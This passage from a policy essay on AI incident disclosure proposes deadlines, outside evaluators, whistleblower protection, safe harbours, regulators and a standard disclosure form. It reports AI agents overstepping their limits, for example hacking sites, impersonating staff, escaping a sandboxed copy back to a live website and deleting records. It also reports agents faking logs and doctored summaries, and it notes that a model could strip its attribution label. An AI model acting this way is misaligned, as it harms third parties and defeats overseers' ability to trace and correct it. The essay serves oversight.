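A short deadline can also lead a lab to publish a wrong account, as Anthropic's July post showed. OpenAI's framework allows, but does not require, an initial notice before an investigation is complete. If that notice were compulsory and marked as preliminary, a lab could publish early without committing itself to an explanation.

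Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have adopted similar deadlines. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### Which incidents count

A lab can avoid a disclosure deadline by deciding that an event isn't an incident. According to The Next Web, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but the wiki activity as something closer to a research finding. A rule that defined incidents by what the model did would leave less room for such judgements.

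GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the 2026 cases arose in those settings. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in state laws in California, New York or Illinois.

The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding, so OpenAI may not have had to report. If an unclear threshold means that only labs that report risk an investigation, a cautious lawyer will advise against reporting. A clear, lower threshold removes this disadvantage by requiring every lab to report.

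The main objection is that a busy lab may have thousands of near misses to report. They are also hard to count. OpenAI, for example, treated 27 doctored summaries as one case. The approach used in medicine works here too, with urgent reports for severe or unexpected events and periodic batches for the rest. OpenAI's six cases amounted to such a batch.

A duty to publish would also need a larger penalty than California's current maximum of $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, publishing an incident cost a lab $50 million, so the lab would rather pay the fine.

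### Outsiders with access to the records

Outside evaluators can lead a lab to admit an incident by making exposure more likely, so their right to publish matters as much as their access. In an earlier example, a lab did better to admit an incident if the chance of exposure was above 25%. If evaluators working inside the lab would find the incident 30% of the time and could publish it, that alone would be enough for the lab to admit it. But if the lab could stop them from publishing half of what they found, the chance would fall to 15% and the lab would keep quiet.

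The best evidence that outside checks work comes from Anthropic, whose staff found the company's fourth incident themselves while gathering transcripts for METR's review.

#### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other frontier labs to do the same. The evaluators' tasks would include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

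A right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a disclosure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate but hard for outsiders to test.

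METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law could require this right and such a table for every outside review, and require that a regulator receive the unredacted version. Labs could still keep secrets from the public, but the regulator would see any embarrassing facts they removed.

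Giving outside reviewers access to unpublished documents can be useful even when few of the documents are later released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an August report by Anthropic. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nothing in the public version was false, so only someone who had read both versions could spot the difference in emphasis.

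OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These delays need a limit, because otherwise a lab could postpone publication until after a product launch or a share sale.

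Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many of those staff would fail the independence test for accountants, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the most serious, because an evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access. METR's blunt description of the redactions suggests that it has not been timid so far, but only a law or a long contract could protect a less confident evaluator.

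A similar problem arises when a lab pays its own evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all large labs, with a regulator choosing the evaluator, would remove the lab's power to reward a lenient one.

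Evaluators' reports also need to lead to action. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen would add, among other things, measurement standards, channels for telling affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

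#### Independent investigations

Unlike an embedded evaluator, who watches a lab continuously, an investigator reconstructs a single incident. GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants a dedicated agency to carry them out. The biggest change would be who sets the scope. A public investigator could have examined how OpenAI's staff handled the June alert, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave out.

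Such an agency would need people with scarce technical skills, and its investigations would have to be quick to be useful, because labs replace their models every few months. But it would have few labs to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five at the frontier and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

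Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI proposes specifying the data that labs must preserve. It also asks for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to the company running it. If OpenAI's agents had carried a reliable label in May, RubyGems could have called OpenAI that week. Attribution would also give labs less reason to avoid looking for incidents, because outsiders could trace more of them. A model that is breaking rules might remove a label it controls, so the lab would have to attach the label to the network traffic, where the model can't change it.

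#### Testing by rivals

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for the large American labs and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release.

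Rival labs have the skill to find faults in each other's models and little reason to hide them, though they may exaggerate what they find. A larger limitation for safety incidents is that they test a finished model and can't see the other lab's logs. They could still check a lab's explanation of an incident. For example, if Google had published a working copy of the test in which Gemini broke into three companies, another lab could have run it many times to see whether Gemini usually stopped.

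### Staff who talk to outsiders

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from a lab's employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

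The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what information was shared and on what terms. Either way, the remaining employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can be among the grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bars retaliation against staff who report misconduct, but it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Employees who are unsure whether a conversation is authorised will probably avoid it. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to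 the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but that list does not include private evaluators.

A lab needs to protect some information, such as the defences around its models' weights, and can't leave every employee to decide what to share. It could bind evaluators to the same confidentiality as staff and then treat anything an employee tells them as authorised by default. If the lab thought an employee had shared too much, an outside arbitrator could rule on the case before any dismissal. OpenAI will need an arrangement like this, because in November, a month after the dismissals, it named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

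### Protection for those who report

Aviation has the best-known example of protected reporting. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and now runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports, look for hazards and send out warnings.

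The FAA adds limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. NASA does not keep reports about crimes and accidents anonymous, and it passes them to the authorities.

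NASA has received about two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes under these terms. It is hard to tell how much safer the reports made flying, because airlines and regulators changed many other things over the same period.

#### What a safe harbour would change for a lab

A safe harbour rule protects those who report promptly and honestly from some penalties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends pilot projects.

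In the earlier example, a lab had reason to search its logs only if outsiders would trace more than half of incidents. A safe harbour that cut the lab's cost of publishing an incident from $50 million to $30 million would lower that threshold to 30%.

Immunity that encourages labs to disclose incidents could also make them less careful about preventing them. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If an incident costs the lab $50 million, the precaution saves $5 million on average, so the lab takes it. If a safe harbour lowers the cost of an incident to $30 million, the precaution saves only $3 million on average, so the lab drops it. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to back up a lab's other duties.

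Attaching conditions to the safe harbour can resolve much of this conflict. If it covers only labs that had taken the precaution, a lab without the precaution expects to lose 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. A lab that takes it pays $4 million and expects to lose another $3 million, or $7 million in total, so the lab again chooses to take it. The aviation rules do something similar by excluding deliberate acts and accidents. An AI safe harbour could also remove only the fines and leave victims free to claim compensation. *Responsible Reporting* also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would deter labs from using a sanitised account to gain immunity.

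Aviation's incident reporting is an imperfect model for AI labs for two reasons. Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are thousands of them, but an unnamed report about a frontier model could only have come from one of about five labs. And NASA's reports help airlines avoid hazards without telling passengers which airline had the problem. A similar scheme for AI would spread lessons between labs but give customers no better way to judge them. To help customers, the rules should require a lab to publish at least a summary of the incident to qualify for protection.

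#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

American labs now face something closer to the opposite of a safe harbour. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies also received such demands.

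Whether this deters disclosure depends on which labs the FTC investigates. In the earlier example, a lab suffered 5 units of harm if it admitted an incident and 20 if someone exposed it. Suppose an inquiry adds 3 units. If inquiries follow only incidents that become public, admission does 8 units of harm and exposure 23, so the lab will disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 35%, up from 25%. If every large lab faces an inquiry regardless, the threshold returns to 25%. The FTC may then find hidden incidents in the documents, which raises the chance of exposure.

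Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs that published most over the summer, were the first confirmed targets, so rivals could easily conclude that publishing invites subpoenas. People at other companies also received demands, which weakens that conclusion. The FTC can also act against deceptive statements to consumers, including broken promises, so its powers suit cases where a lab said one thing publicly and knew another. That makes a lab's published account more credible, but it also gives the lab a reason to promise less, for example by not setting a disclosure deadline that it could miss. If the FTC announced that it would count prompt and accurate disclosure in a lab's favour, it could punish concealment without discouraging labs from reporting.

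### Duties shared with suppliers and rivals

Irregular knew in late July that one fault had affected four labs, but it had no duty to tell anyone except its clients. A rule could require a testing supplier to notify every affected client and a regulator within a few days. A lab deciding whether to stay silent would then know that the regulator already knew it was affected. Suppliers depend on labs for work and might hesitate to report a client, but a legal duty would make reporting easier because a client can hardly blame a supplier for obeying the law.

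*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident that both parties chose to make public. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They probed it for hidden pages, tried to break into its database and impersonated Epoch staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real site.

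Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory's described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch's proposed that evaluation firms get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it was certain the other would publish. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect, but a legal duty for suppliers to notify would create the same certainty.

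#### The planned standards body

The large labs already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how they use it are unclear. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modeled on FINRA, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in July he had proposed a body that would test models before release and get most of its money from industry.

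If the body also copied FINRA's reporting rules, labs would have to report incidents to it within a set time of when they should have known about them. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so investors can check a broker's history before investing. A similar public register for labs would make a missing report easier to notice, as the newspaper supplement did for streetcar companies.

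Competition law limits what rival labs may agree on. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, sees no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Warning a rival about a shared fault should raise few concerns, but agreeing on which incidents not to publish would be much harder to defend because customers would be unable to compare labs.

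Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. If three labs that dislike publicity wrote the disclosure rules, they could set the reporting threshold so high that they could all comply without disclosing anything. Giving smaller labs, customers and past victims seats on the body that writes the rules would make this harder.

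#### Governments

Fischer and Presta report that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that wants incidents disclosed immediately, has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for telling federal officials. A requirement to disclose "immediately" has little force until someone defines when the duty begins and what happens to a lab that is late, even if it sounds stricter than six business days. The Pentagon also buys AI from some of the labs, so it is a less neutral recipient than NASA.

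The October guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA is more precise about what to do after an incident. Labs should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. OpenAI's faked activity logs show why logs should be hard to tamper with, and its quick restart of hacking tests in July shows why controls should be strengthened first. But the guidance is voluntary, and a lab can claim to follow it without proof. GovAI proposes that regulators check that labs carry out their repairs and pass the lessons on.

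International commitments are looser. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The agreement promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed an international pilot for incident reports so that lessons reach other countries and companies, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, independent verification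 and protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in regulation.

### A specimen disclosure form

These schemes would work better if labs answered the same questions every time. Two days after Meta's admission, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent the company a long list of questions, asking for a time-stamped timeline, the model's full instructions, the methods Meta had used to establish the model's aims, and any earlier undisclosed incidents (Blunt Rochester, 2026). With a standard form, labs would provide such information routinely.

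The form below is based on that letter, the proposals above and the gaps in the 2026 accounts. A lab could leave an entry out of the public version to protect a victim or avoid exposing an unrepaired flaw, but it would have to mark the omission, give a reason and send the full entry to the regulator.

| Field | What the lab enters | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Case and version | a number shared with the victim and supplier; preliminary or final; changes since the last version | readers never learned that Anthropic had withdrawn its July explanation |
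| Timeline | first harmful act, first alert, first staff report, confirmation, and each notice to outsiders | OpenAI's July post gave no date for its own detection of the attack |
| Source | who noticed first, and whether a journalist or victim had made contact | Google spoke only after a newspaper's enquiry |
| Victims | how many, whom the lab contacted and by what route | OpenAI emailed a public inbox about the Medicare breach |
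| Actions | the most severe first, including any data changed or deleted | Anthropic's July post omitted deleted records |
| Set-up | model, instructions, safeguards and internet access | AISI's and Anthropic's tests looked comparable but were not |
| Search | records searched and left out, comparable runs, and how the lab tested its search | Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts |
| Other cases | everything else the search found, including milder events | "no others of similar severity" can hide a list |
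| Earlier warnings | each alert, who saw it and what they decided | OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert |
| Cause | the explanation, the evidence for it and the results of replays | one model's decision to stop may have been luck |
| Shared faults | suppliers involved and other labs warned | four incidents with one cause looked unrelated |
| Outside review | who reviewed the case, who set the scope, and whether redactions affect the findings | OpenAI's own safeguards fell outside METR's investigation |
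| Repairs | each change, its date and who will check it | Anthropic's model filed 19 more visa forms after the company promised better monitoring |
| Signature | a named executive, liable for statements known to be false | a polished account costs a careless lab no more than a careful one |
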